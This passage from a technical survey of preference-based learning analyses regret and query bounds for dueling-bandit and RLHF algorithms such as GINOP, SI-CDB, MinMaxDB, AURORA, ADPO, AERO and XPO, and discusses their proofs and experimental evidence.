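With β = 9.9, the learner needs about 700 comparisons to rule out the rival. If a and b had equal rewards, a rival with the same 2.3-unit error would predict a win rate of 91 percent, and the learner would need about 18 comparisons. If the true rate were 99.9 percent and the rival predicted 99.99 percent, the learner would need about 7,000.

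This effect is called saturation. It comes from the slope of the logistic curve, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is ¼ at z = 0, about 0.01 at z = 4.6, and shrinks roughly like e^(−|z|) after that. The constant κ from the earlier bounds is the inverse of this slope at the largest possible reward difference, 2B:

κ = 1/σ′(2B) = e^(2B) + 2 + e^(−2B).

For B = 5, this is about 22,000.

### Good pairs are nearly even

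A learner with low regret cannot keep comparing lopsided pairs, because the reward difference between two options is at most the sum of their regrets, which is twice their average regret. The table shows what this implies when B = 5.

| Average regret | Largest possible reward difference | Smallest possible slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.248 |

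Once both options are close to the best, the slope is therefore close to ¼, however large κ is.

Zhang and colleagues stress that this requires controlling the regret of both options. Suppose option a has reward 5, b has 4 and c has −5, and the learner wants to know whether a's reward is 5 or 4. Option a beats c 99.995 percent of the time if its reward is 5 and 99.988 percent if it is 4, and telling these rates apart takes about 300,000 comparisons. Against b, the rates are 73 and 50 percent, and about 90 comparisons are enough. A learner that always offers a and c has zero weak regret, so a guarantee on weak regret does not rule out this choice. Its average regret is 5 per round, compared with 0.5 for a and b. Limiting average regret therefore pushes the learner towards the more informative pair, which helps even if only the better option matters in the end.

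Turning this into a theorem requires a bound on how much the learner loses before it reaches nearly even pairs, and a measure of the function class that does not reintroduce a dependence on κ.

### How κ returns through the eluder dimension

The earlier regret bound had a factor of √κ because it converted errors in predicted answers into errors in reward. One could try to avoid this conversion by defining independence through the log loss. A pair z is then ε-independent of the earlier pairs if some candidate has a total expected excess loss of at most ε on them but more than ε on z. The confidence set limits the total on past pairs to 4β, so κ does not enter there.

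The exponential factor can enter through the dimension instead. Bakhtiari and colleagues study a learner that tries one option at a time, where a logistic or similar curve turns a linear score into an average cost. They prove that the dimension defined this way can grow exponentially with the range of the scores.

The constants in the lower bound of Bakhtiari and colleagues are small. For the logistic curve, the bound exceeds the number of features only when there are about 100 features and scores go as low as −250. The result rules out a general bound without κ, but it gives little idea of how large the dimension is when B = 5.

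Their upper bound suggests that the exponential growth comes from candidates whose scores are far from the true ones. If every candidate's scores are within r of the true ones, the dimension is at most of order d·e^r, up to logarithms. For candidates within one unit, the dimension is of order d.

### Localization and the disputed term

Bakhtiari and colleagues use this to split the rounds into two groups. In the version of the argument that Ben Yahmed and colleagues criticise, a round is local if the learner's optimistic function lies in a small neighbourhood of the true one. The dimension of this neighbourhood multiplies √T in the regret bound, and every other round adds at most 1, the maximum regret for a single round. The split is used only in the proof, and the algorithm has no separate phase for it. In logistic bandits, the learner tries one option at a time and gets a yes or no. An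 earlier algorithm for that setting (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2022) does have a separate phase, a warm-up that explores until the confidence set is small. The analysis of M-AUPO, a method for ranking sets of options covered in a later section, also uses a warm-up argument.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that nothing limits the number of non-local rounds. For linear scores, the neighbourhood contains only functions within one unit of the truth on *every* option, but the proof counts only the rounds in which the function is wrong by more than one unit on the option the learner *tries*. Suppose an option is so poor that the learner stops trying it while its score is still uncertain by three units. The optimistic function may then be wrong about that option in every later round, which makes all those rounds non-local. The extra term can therefore grow in proportion to T, even though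 the error causes no regret.

The objection was correct. In a revised version, Bakhtiari and colleagues thank Marc Abeille, one of GINOP's authors, for pointing out "a serious error". They now call a round local if the chosen function's expected excess loss *on the option tried* is at most some threshold η. Since the function's total excess loss on earlier options is at most 4β, the usual eluder argument limits the number of non-local rounds to

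(4β/η + 1) · d_loc(η, η) + 1.

Here d_loc(ε, η) is the localized eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which each pair is ω-independent of those before it, for a single threshold ω between ε and η. The unrestricted version has no upper limit on ω.

For linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove that a small enough η removes κ from the dimension. If a sequence is independent at a threshold ω ≤ σ′(2B)/4, then for each pair in it, some candidate has an excess loss above ω on that pair. Moving this candidate's weights towards the true weights until that loss is exactly ω can only lower its losses on the earlier pairs. Its error in the reward difference is then at most √(2ω/σ′(2B)) on each of these pairs, even if the slope of σ there is as small as possible. This bound is about 0.7 at the largest allowed ω.

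Over such a short distance, the slope of the logistic curve changes by a factor of at most about 2. The excess loss is therefore within a constant factor of the squared error times the true slope. We can then multiply each feature difference by the square root of its slope and apply the determinant argument from the section on the eluder dimension, which limits the sequence to order d·log(1 + B²/ε) pairs.

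### SI-CDB's theorem

SI-CDB uses the corrected form of localization. Its two reward functions have errors e₁ and e₂ on the compared pair. The selection rule guarantees that the combined regret of the two options, which is twice the average regret, is at most e₁ + 2e₂. In the proof, a round is local if both errors are at most a fixed number u.

1. In a local round, combined regret is at most 3u. The true reward difference is therefore at most 3u, and the two estimated differences are at most 4u.
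2. The slope over this range is at least σ′(4u), so each squared error is at most 2/σ′(4u) times the excess loss. The excess loss is at most u²/8, because the slope never exceeds ¼.
3. The eluder argument limits the total excess loss over local rounds to Γ_u, which is of order β · d_loc(1/T, u²/8), up to logarithms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, regret over these rounds is of order √(T·Γ_u/σ′(4u)).
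4. In every other round, at least one error exceeds u, so its excess loss exceeds u²/(2κ) even where the curve is flattest. The number of such rounds is of order κβ·d_loc/u², with the dimension measured at scale u²/(2κ). Each of them adds at most 4B to combined regret.

The total is of order

√(T·Γ_u/σ′(4u)) + κBβ·d_loc/u².

The learner never has to choose u. The bound holds for every value, so the best one applies.

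For linear rewards, β is of order Bd. The dimension bound above holds only at scales up to σ′(2B)/4, so Zhang and colleagues set u = √σ′(2B), which is about 0.007 when B = 5. The result, up to logarithms, is

d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)².

The second term contains κ² because the number of non-local rounds contributes one factor of κ and the tiny u contributes another. The second factor is probably an artefact of the proof. For single options with linear scores, Bakhtiari and colleagues show that the error on the option tried exceeds one unit in at most order κdβ rounds, which has only one factor of κ.

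The objection from Ben Yahmed and colleagues does not apply to SI-CDB's proof, because both errors concern the pair that the person compares. The learner can misjudge an abandoned option forever without adding any non-local rounds. The drawback is a very large second term. Zhang and colleagues calculate the localized dimension only for linear rewards, and the size of either term for other classes remains an open question.

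### GINOP's theorem

Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid splitting the rounds by building the slope into the definition of independence. Let Δ*(z) be the true reward difference on a pair z and Δ_r(z) the difference under candidate r. The pair is independent of the earlier ones at scale ε if some candidate r has a total expected excess loss of at most ε² on them, but

σ′(Δ*(z)) · (Δ_r(z) − Δ*(z))² > ε².

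The locally sensitive eluder dimension, d_σ, is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which each pair is independent of the earlier ones at the same scale, which must be at least ε.

For small errors, the weighted square on the left is about twice the excess loss, but for large errors the two can differ greatly. If the true reward difference is 10 and a candidate rates the two options as equal, the excess loss is 0.69, but the weighted square is only 0.0045. GINOP's dimension therefore gives little weight to mistakes about pairs that are lopsided under the true reward. A good learner seldom needs to compare such pairs.

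This definition needs no upper limit on the scale. Even for a linear candidate far from the truth, the excess loss on a past pair is at least the weighted square divided by a multiple of 1 + B. Both halves of the definition then involve the same weighted squares, and the determinant argument gives a dimension of order d times a polynomial in B.

The regret proof starts from the fact that GINOP's average regret ρ_t is at most the pair width ω_t. Write s_t for the slope at the true reward difference of the compared pair. That difference is at most 2ρ_t, and the slope changes by at most ¼ per unit, so

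¼ ≤ s_t + ρ_t/2, and hence ½ ≤ √s_t + √(ρ_t/2).

Multiplying by 2ω_t and summing over the rounds gives

R_T ≤ Σ ω_t ≤ 2 Σ √s_t · ω_t + √2 Σ √ρ_t · ω_t.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most √(2·R_T·Σ ω_t²). Regret now appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

R_T ≤ 4 Σ √s_t · ω_t + 4 Σ ω_t².

The first sum weights each width by the slope of its own pair, so the eluder argument applies without κ. The second has no such weights. Since s_t is at least 1/κ, it is at most κ times the weighted version. With N_T for the covering number, the theorem is, up to logarithms,

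R_T ≤ √(T · log N_T · d_σ) + κ · log N_T · d_σ².

The log covering number and the dimension are under the square root along with T. For linear rewards, each is of order d, which gives d√T + κd³.

The power of d in the second term seems too high. Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound the sum of squares with a general lemma that produces d_σ². Sorting the squared widths from largest to smallest, as in the earlier eluder proof, would instead give d_σ times a logarithm, and κd² for linear rewards.

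For kernel classes the difference matters more, because the log covering number and d_σ are both of order γ_T, the information gain. The theorem then gives γ_T√T + κγ_T³. If γ_T grows like T^(2/7), as for the Matérn kernel in the earlier example, the first term grows like T^(11/14) and the second like T^(6/7), so the second term, which also carries the factor κ, eventually becomes larger. Sorting replaces γ_T³ with γ_T², which grows like T^(4/7), more slowly than the first term.

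### Are comparisons as good as scores?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. For linear rewards, the first term of their bound matches Russo and Van Roy's bound for scores in its order in d and T. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) proved that no algorithm for linear preferences can have regret below order d√T, so the first terms of the GINOP and SI-CDB bounds have the best possible dependence on d and T. Earlier linear algorithms, including Saha's, have a bound of κd√T. The dependence on B is less settled. SI-CDB's first term contains √B, while GINOP's d√T omits a factor of about B that comes from its confidence radius and dimension.

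Comparisons have an advantage over yes-or-no answers about single options. In a logistic bandit, an option with score r gets a yes with probability σ(r), and the answers saturate when the best option nearly always gets a yes. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021) obtain regret of order d√(σ′*·T) + κ, measured in the probability of a yes, where σ′* is the slope at the best option's score. In units of reward, the first term becomes d√(T/σ′*). If the best option gets a yes 99 percent of the time, 1/√σ′* is about 10. With comparisons, the best pair is the best option against itself, where the slope is always ¼, so the corresponding factor is 2. Going by the first terms alone, the yes-or-no learner needs about 25 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

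Numerical scores can still be much more informative than comparisons. When two options have equal rewards, one comparison gives as much information about their reward difference as a direct measurement whose noise has a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting one score from another is equally informative if the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If that standard deviation is 0.5, one pair of scores gives as much information as eight comparisons. The claim of equal efficiency is about how regret grows and does not account for constant factors like this.

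It also leaves out the second term, which is very large for ordinary reward ranges. The next table shows regret in millions for d = 10 and B = 5, ignoring constants, logarithms and the extra powers of B. The third bound, √κ·d√T, comes from the earlier argument with the ordinary eluder dimension. It also applies to GINOP, because that argument only requires average regret to be below the pair width.

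| Rounds | Largest possible regret | κd√T | √κ·d√T | d√T + κd³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 | 22 |
| 10⁶ | 10 | 220 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 10⁸ | 1,000 | 2,200 | 15 | 22 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 22,000 | 150 | 23 |
| 10¹² | 10,000,000 | 220,000 | 1,500 | 32 |

GINOP's first term exceeds its second only after about 5 × 10¹² rounds, or 5 × 10¹⁰ with κd² in place of κd³. Until about 200 million rounds, the older √κ bound is the better guarantee for the same algorithm. SI-CDB's second term is about 10¹², and its first term needs more than 10²¹ rounds to match it. No annotation project will run for anywhere near that many rounds, so at this reward range the theorems do not show that comparisons match scores in practice.

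They do not explain GINOP's good experimental results either. In its linear test with ten features, κd³ can be as large as 57,000, while regret over 2,000 rounds cannot exceed 8,000.

An exponential term may not be necessary. Zhang and colleagues note that SE-POPO, a language-model training algorithm covered in a later section, achieves a reward guarantee polynomial in B by updating its source of reference options in stages.

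## Regression oracles and asking for fewer comparisons

GINOP and SI-CDB search a confidence set in every round, which is usually intractable for a rich function class. Keeping a separate weight for every candidate doesn't reduce the computation. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) notes that Exp4, a classic bandit algorithm with the best possible regret, takes time proportional to the number of candidates. For the ten-feature linear class in an earlier example, the covering list could have e^113 entries.

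Fitting a single model to data is much easier, and machine learning has good tools for it. One can therefore assume access to a routine that predicts answers well, called a regression oracle, and base exploration on its predictions.

### Prediction without a confidence set

Write the answer as y = 1 if a wins and y = −1 if b wins. Its expected value is the margin of a over b,

m(a, b) = 2·P(a beats b) − 1,

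so a win probability of 0.731 is a margin of 0.462. In each round the oracle receives the context and the pair, predicts the margin, and then sees y. The assumption is that, on any sequence of pairs, its total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most Reg(T), a known quantity that grows more slowly than T.

Noise in the answers adds the same expected amount to the squared error of the true margins and to that of the oracle's predictions. Under realizability, the expected total squared distance between the predictions and the true margins is therefore at most Reg(T). For a class of N functions, a known forecasting method achieves Reg(T) of at most 2 log N. With 1,000 functions, this bound is 13.8, or an average squared distance of at most 0.0014 per round over 10,000 rounds.

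This guarantee covers only the pairs that the learner offers. If option c never appears, the oracle can be wrong about it forever, so the learner must offer each option often enough to detect errors that would lead to bad choices.

### Best-response regret

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, turn the oracle's predictions into a lottery over options. They measure the lottery against an opponent who knows the true margins and the lottery's probabilities, but not which options it will draw. The best-response regret of a round is the largest average margin that such an opponent can expect:

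max over i of ½ · E[ m(i, a_t) + m(i, b_t) ].

Under Bradley–Terry, the opponent picks the option with the highest reward, and this regret is twice the average regret measured in win probabilities. The definition also makes sense for cyclic preferences, such as the earlier cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.6. If the learner always offers a with itself, the opponent picks c and wins by 0.2. If the learner always offers a and b, the opponent picks a, which ties with a and beats b by 0.2, for an average margin of 0.1. To reach zero regret, the learner must randomise by playing the von Neumann winner, which here picks each option equally often.

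Dudík and colleagues compared the learner with a single policy chosen for the whole run. Best-response regret is stricter, up to a term of order √(T log(|Π|/δ)) for a list Π of policies, because it lets the opponent change its choice with every context. Dudík and colleagues gave one algorithm with optimal regret that was too slow to run, and a faster one whose regret grew like T^(2/3). Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm is efficient and its regret grows at the optimal rate, given realizability and an oracle.

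### Turning predictions into a lottery

The algorithm, MinMaxDB, has one setting, γ, which controls how strongly it favours options that look good. With K options, each round goes as follows.

1. The learner asks the oracle for the predicted margin ŷ(a, b) of every pair, and sets ŷ(b, a) = −ŷ(a, b).
2. It finds probabilities p(1), …, p(K) such that every option i satisfies

   Σ_b ŷ(i, b)·p(b) + 2/(γ·p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.

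3. It draws both options independently from p and offers them.
4. It passes the pair and the answer to the oracle.

The sum in step 2 is the margin by which the oracle predicts option i will beat the lottery. The other term is large when the lottery rarely picks i. An option can therefore have a low probability only if the oracle predicts it will lose to the lottery by a clear margin.

Suppose the oracle has learned the margins of the running example, where a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The margins are 0.462 for a over b and for b over c, and 0.762 for a over c. With γ = 100, the limit is 0.15. A uniform lottery fails because a would beat it by 0.41. Always choosing a also fails because the other two options would have probability zero. Probabilities of 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03 satisfy all three conditions. The learner then compares an option with itself in 87 percent of rounds, which is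 a drawback of keeping regret low once it has a favourite.

When preferences come from rewards between 0 and 1, inverse gap weighting can replace step 2. Each option other than the apparent best gets probability 1/(K + γ·gap), where K is the number of options and the gap is how far the option's predicted reward falls below that of the apparent best. The apparent best gets the remaining probability. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* explains that the choice is uniform when γ = 0 and greedy when γ is very large.

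### Why the lottery works

Suppose the opponent plays option i with probability q(i). Let e_i be the oracle's average error about the margin of i over an option drawn from p. The opponent's true margin is its predicted margin plus Σ q(i)·e_i. For each option,

q(i)·e_i ≤ q(i)²/(γ·p(i)) + (γ/4)·p(i)·e_i².

Averaging the condition in step 2 over q limits the predicted margin to 5K/γ − (2/γ)·Σ q(i)/p(i). The subtracted sum more than cancels the first term above, because q(i)² is at most q(i). What remains is

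regret in the round ≤ 5K/γ + (γ/4) × (expected squared error on the offered pair).

The oracle's guarantee limits the total of the squared errors. Adding up the rounds and setting γ = √(20KT/Reg(T)) gives

total regret ≤ √(5·K·T·Reg(T)).

It remains to show that suitable probabilities always exist. If the opponent had to reveal q before the learner chose p, the learner could copy q, mixed with a small uniform share of K/γ. The predicted margin of q against itself averages zero, since ŷ(a, b) = −ŷ(b, a). The uniform share adds at most K/γ, and the terms 2/(γ·p(i)), averaged over q, add at most 4K/γ, so the total is at most 5K/γ. By the minimax theorem, the learner can do equally well when it has to choose p first.

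This argument uses only the fact that one option's win is the other's loss. It doesn't refer to a reward, so it covers cyclic preferences as well as Bradley–Terry preferences.

For a finite class of N functions, MinMaxDB's regret is of order √(KT log N), where K is the number of options in each context. This bound does not depend on the eluder dimension, which can be in the billions for a single ReLU unit with 20 inputs. If each context offers only ten options, the bound for such a unit depends on those ten options and on how hard the prediction problem is. The exponential lower bounds for these units apply when the learner must search a huge set of options, in which case K is also huge.

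### What the oracle assumption hides

The oracle has to predict well on every sequence of pairs, because the learner's choices determine which pairs it gets. Fast methods with such guarantees exist for some classes, but some guarantees are stronger than others. For margins that are linear in d features, one forecaster has Reg(T) of order d log T, which gives regret of order √(dKT), up to logarithms. Online gradient descent is simpler but has Reg(T) of order √T, so regret grows like T^(3/4). Saha and Krishnamurthy list the same T^(3/4) rate for kernel classes.

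For a finite class, the method that achieves 2 log N updates a weight for each of the N candidates in every round, which is also what made Exp4 impractical. So the general rate of √(KT log N) does not by itself imply a fast algorithm, and training a deep network by gradient descent has no general guarantee of this kind.

When margins are a logistic function of a linear score, one efficient oracle has Reg(T) of order κ²d log T, so the regret bound again includes a factor of κ. Another oracle avoids κ, but its Reg(T) grows as √T instead of log T.

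Both the computation and the regret of MinMaxDB grow with the number of options, K. Each round, it needs K(K − 1)/2 predictions, which is 190 for 20 responses and about 500,000 for 1,000, and then solves a convex problem with K unknowns. Its regret grows with √K. When preferences are linear in d features, algorithms that compute explicit widths have regret of order d√T, which is better than √(dKT) once K exceeds d. With no contexts and no structure, a function class must describe about K² separate margins, so the bound becomes √(K³T), a factor of K above the best possible rate. A language model has far too many possible responses to treat each one as an option, so K has to be the size of a short list sampled from the model, and the guarantee is only relative to the best response on that list.

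The realizability assumption is also harder to remove with comparisons than with scores. For scored bandits, *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) proves regret of order √(KT log N), up to logarithms, against the best of N policies without assuming realizability. The result assumes that the learner can sample contexts freely and that losses are fixed in advance. Saha and Krishnamurthy give an example in which one common proof technique for scored bandits fails with comparisons. Option a always beats b and ties with c, while b beats c by a tiny margin ε. Estimating how far c falls short requires comparing it with b, and offering b always adds regret because a beats it. The technique needs estimates accurate to about 1/√t for every policy, which would require offering b in a constant fraction of rounds. The example doesn't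 rule out other techniques.

### Deciding whether to ask

MinMaxDB asks for an answer in every round, even when the best option is already clear. A learner's query complexity is the number of rounds in which it asks for an answer. In the other rounds it still offers two options, and those options count towards regret. A search engine, for example, must show results to every user but need not ask each one for feedback.

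*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents AURORA, an algorithm that combines an oracle with a confidence set.

1. It keeps every candidate whose predictions on past questions lie within a total squared distance β of the predictions that the oracle made at the time.
2. For the new context, it lists the options that are best under at least one surviving candidate.
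3. If the list has one option, AURORA offers it twice and asks nothing.
4. Otherwise it asks. It computes w_t, the largest disagreement between surviving candidates about any pair on the list. While the sum of these widths is below √(KT/β), it draws both options uniformly from the list. After that it draws them from a MinMaxDB lottery restricted to the list.

AURORA requests a comparison only when disagreement about rewards affects the choice. If one candidate assigns a, b and c the rewards 2, 1 and 0 and another assigns them 2, 0 and 1, both rank a first, and AURORA requests no comparison. If the second instead assigns them 1, 0 and 2, it ranks c first, so AURORA requests one.

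Unlike MinMaxDB, AURORA requires transitive preferences, so that every candidate has a best option. Its bounds use the gap Δ, the smallest lead of the best option over any other in any context, and the eluder dimension d at scale Δ. Up to logarithms,

regret ≤ min{ √(KTβ), K²β²d/Δ },
questions ≤ min{ T, K³β³d²/Δ² }.

The gap Δ matters because AURORA requests a comparison only when some surviving candidate ranks another option above the true best one. That candidate is wrong about the pair by at least Δ, so the width w_t is at least Δ. The eluder argument limits how often the learner can compare a pair that wide. Uniform sampling draws the widest pair with probability at least 1/K², which introduces a factor of K². In the uniform phase, the widths therefore add up to at most about K²βd/Δ.

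The d² in the query bound comes from runs in which the uniform phase ends. This can happen only if √(KT/β) is below K²βd/Δ, which means that T is below K³β³d²/Δ². For these runs, the query bound counts every round. In a longer run the phase never ends, and dividing the sum of widths by Δ limits the number of questions to about K²βd/Δ². With five options, β = 10, d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, this sharper limit is 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, but it applies only to runs longer than 1.25 billion rounds. In shorter runs, the theorem does not guarantee that AURORA will skip any questions.

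Halving the gap doubles the regret bound but quadruples the query bound, because telling apart two options that differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² answers, while each wrong choice adds only Δ to the regret. A learner could ask fewer questions by asking only when w_t exceeds some tolerance ε. It would then need about K²βd/ε² questions, but might add up to ε to its regret in every round when it doesn't ask.

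This conflict is partly unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any learner with worst-case regret of order √(KT) must ask on the order of T questions on some problem with a gap of √(K/T). When only some contexts contain near-ties, their bounds use a count of those contexts instead of the uniform gap.

The method also applies to imitation learning, where an expert guides a sequence of H decisions. The expert compares two actions by how well things would turn out if the expert took over afterwards. A separate copy of AURORA handles each step, which multiplies both bounds by H. The learner can surpass the expert, because an expert may recognise the better of two actions without usually choosing it.

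AURORA has to search the confidence set to find every option that is best under some surviving candidate, and also to compute w_t. The oracle was meant to avoid this kind of search. Sekhari and colleagues leave a practical version of AURORA to future work.

### Fewer labels for language models

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, removed the number of options from the bounds by assuming linear rewards. Their algorithm, APPO, computes a pair's width from an explicit formula and queries the pair only when the width exceeds a threshold. Regret is of order d²/Δ and the number of queries is of order d²/Δ², where d is now the number of features. Setting the threshold requires knowing Δ. The regret covers only one of the two options in each pair. APPO draws the other, the reference option, uniformly at random, so the regret averaged over both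 options can grow in proportion to T.

They also built a version for language models, ADPO, on direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, and treats the log of how much more likely the model makes a response than the reference model does as a measure of reward. ADPO uses a human label when the predicted reward difference is below 1.5, which corresponds to a win probability below 0.82. Otherwise it trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The formula printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, but its text and query counts fit this rule.)

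On a 7-billion-parameter model, ADPO used 32,000 labels, 48 percent fewer than the roughly 62,000 available. Its average score on six benchmarks was 59.01, against 58.66 for DPO with all the labels. But DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels added little. Without pseudo-labels, ADPO scored at most 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. This suggests that the benefit comes more from training on the model's own confident predictions than from choosing good questions. Much of the gain in average score also came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell. The theory of APPO does not apply to ADPO.

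A predicted difference near zero is an imperfect reason to request a comparison, because the prediction may be uncertain or people may really be split. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) separates these cases with 20 small reward models that share one network. For each prompt, the language model generates 20 responses and each reward model selects the best one. AERO divides each batch of prompts by how much these selections disagree. It requests labels for the high-disagreement prompts and uses the reward models' average prediction for the rest. It also discards pairs for which the individual reward models predict a nearly even preference. Like AURORA, AERO checks whether plausible models disagree about the best option, but it uses 20 trained models in place of a confidence set.

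The next table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction following, with the number of labels in brackets. Online DPO labels two fresh responses to every prompt. SEA, an earlier method, uses the same kind of reward models and also samples 20 responses, but does not choose prompts by disagreement.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
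| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO needs at most about half as many labels as online DPO, and 30 to 40 percent fewer than SEA. Only the result for Qwen shows a clear gain in quality over SEA, and the 8-billion-parameter results come from a single run. On Arena-Hard, another test, the 8-billion-parameter models trained with AERO and with online DPO were hardly distinguishable from the model before training.

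A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of prompts matters. When Singhal and colleagues picked the same share of prompts at random to send to the labeller, the average win rate was lower at every label count across three runs. The synthetic labels agreed with the labeller on only 76.4 percent of the pairs checked.

AERO probably still uses more labels than it needs. Its rule splits each batch by comparing the prompts in it with one another, so it keeps requesting labels at a steady rate instead of stopping as AURORA does. In a single run that always sent the top 15 percent of prompts to the labeller, the model reached a win rate of 66 percent against its starting version with 10,400 labels, while AERO reached about 64 percent with 27,000. AERO's saving in labels also requires more computation, about 160 GPU-hours over three runs compared with 67 for online DPO. The labeller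 was a fixed reward model, so its labels were always consistent, unlike those of human annotators.

Other recent results on choosing comparisons conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and found that active selection gave no consistent gain over random pairs and made each cycle about 20 times slower. Its method chose prompts with varied responses, then pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. It did not measure disagreement between plausible models, so the study does not directly test AERO's rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favoured pairs with large predicted differences in quality, but it matched or beat static datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

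The largest reported saving comes from an algorithm that requests a label for every prompt it processes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used it to match conventional training on 200,000 simulated labels with fewer than 20,000. The algorithm updates the model continually and, from sixteen responses to each prompt, selects the pair whose comparison outcome its reward models disagree about most.

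## Choosing the second response in language-model training

Asghari and colleagues draw every candidate response from the model they are training. Other methods draw the second response in each pair from a different model, often an older and weaker one. The choice matters because a language model has far too many possible responses for the learner to search for a good reference option, so the learner has to sample one from some policy, which we call the sampler.

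### Four possible samplers

The sampler can be the reference model, a mixture of all the policies so far, an earlier policy that the learner replaces from time to time, or the current policy. Suppose training started from responses with reward 0 and has since produced policies whose responses have rewards 1 through 6. The learner must now determine whether a new kind of response has reward 6 or 7. The table gives the chance that the new response wins in each case.

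| Sampler | If its reward is 6 | If its reward is 7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (reward 0) | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.0016 |
| Equal mixture of all policies (0 to 6) | 0.862 | 0.934 | 0.071 |
| Policy from one update ago (5) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| Current policy (6) | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |

With the confidence radius of 9.9 from earlier examples, the learner needs about 90 comparisons against the current policy and about 15,000 against the reference model.

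If both responses come from the current policy and it nearly always gives the same one, most pairs contain two copies of that response, and comparing them gives no information. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) warn in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring, even if the reference model produces good responses often enough. Their algorithm, XPO, draws the second response from the reference model. Their proof also covers any other fixed sampler and an equal mixture of the policies so far.

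### From direct preference optimization to XPO

XPO adds one term to the DPO loss. Like DPO, it aims for high reward with a penalty for departing from the reference model. A policy π earns r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for response y to prompt x, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers usually call it β, which already stands for the confidence radius.) For a given reward function r, the best policy under this penalty is

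π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z_r(x),

where Z_r(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + V_r(x), with V_r(x) = λ log Z_r(x).

V_r(x) is the highest average penalised reward that any policy can earn on the prompt. It is the same for every response, so it cancels from the reward difference between two responses. DPO can therefore skip the reward model and put the policy straight into the log loss. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in each pair and y⁻ for the other. The loss is

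L(π) = −Σ log σ( λ log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − λ log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

An optimistic learner would also favour reward functions with a high V_r, since they promise more. But adding a constant to every reward raises V_r without changing the loss. The learner can remove the constant by measuring V_r against the average reward of responses ỹ from the reference model. By the formula for r above,

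V_r(x) − E[r(x, ỹ)] = −λ E[ log(π_r(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)) ].

The right-hand side is large when the policy gives low probability to the responses that the reference model usually produces. XPO therefore chooses the policy that minimises

L(π) + α Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i),

where the sum runs over the second responses drawn so far and α sets the strength of the optimism. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, asks which is better, and minimises this objective again.

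Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which lacks XPO's extra term and draws both responses from the current policy, can fail even when only two responses exist. If the reference model almost never gives the better response, nearly every pair contains the worse one twice. For any λ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best penalised reward for ½e^(1/(8λ)) rounds. With λ = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. XPO's extra term keeps lowering the probability of the worse response, so the better one soon appears in a pair. If the newly tried response then lost its comparisons, the log loss would pull the policy back.

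### What XPO guarantees

The proof starts from an exact formula for how far a policy π falls short. Let e(y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r*(x, y) be the error in the reward that the policy implies for y, up to a constant. With y drawn from π, ỹ from the reference model and π* the best policy under the penalty, the shortfall in penalised reward is

λ E[log π(ỹ|x) − log π*(ỹ|x)] + E[e(y) − e(ỹ)].

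The optimism term reduces the first part. The second part is the error in the predicted reward difference on the kind of pair that the person compares, as in the proofs for GINOP and SI-CDB. A coverage coefficient, C, replaces the eluder dimension used in those proofs. It limits how often a policy can fit the past pairs well and still be wrong about its own new pairs.

The coverage coefficients in an earlier section compared good policies with one that the learner could already sample from. XPO's version is more generous, because the comparison can be with any distribution μ, even one the learner doesn't know:

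C = min over μ of the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x), over all policies in the class and all responses.

For a single prompt, C is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to that response. In the two-response example, C is at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better response. But if the class has a separate policy for each of ten billion responses, C is ten billion. XPO is therefore still subject to the lower bounds for searching among many options.

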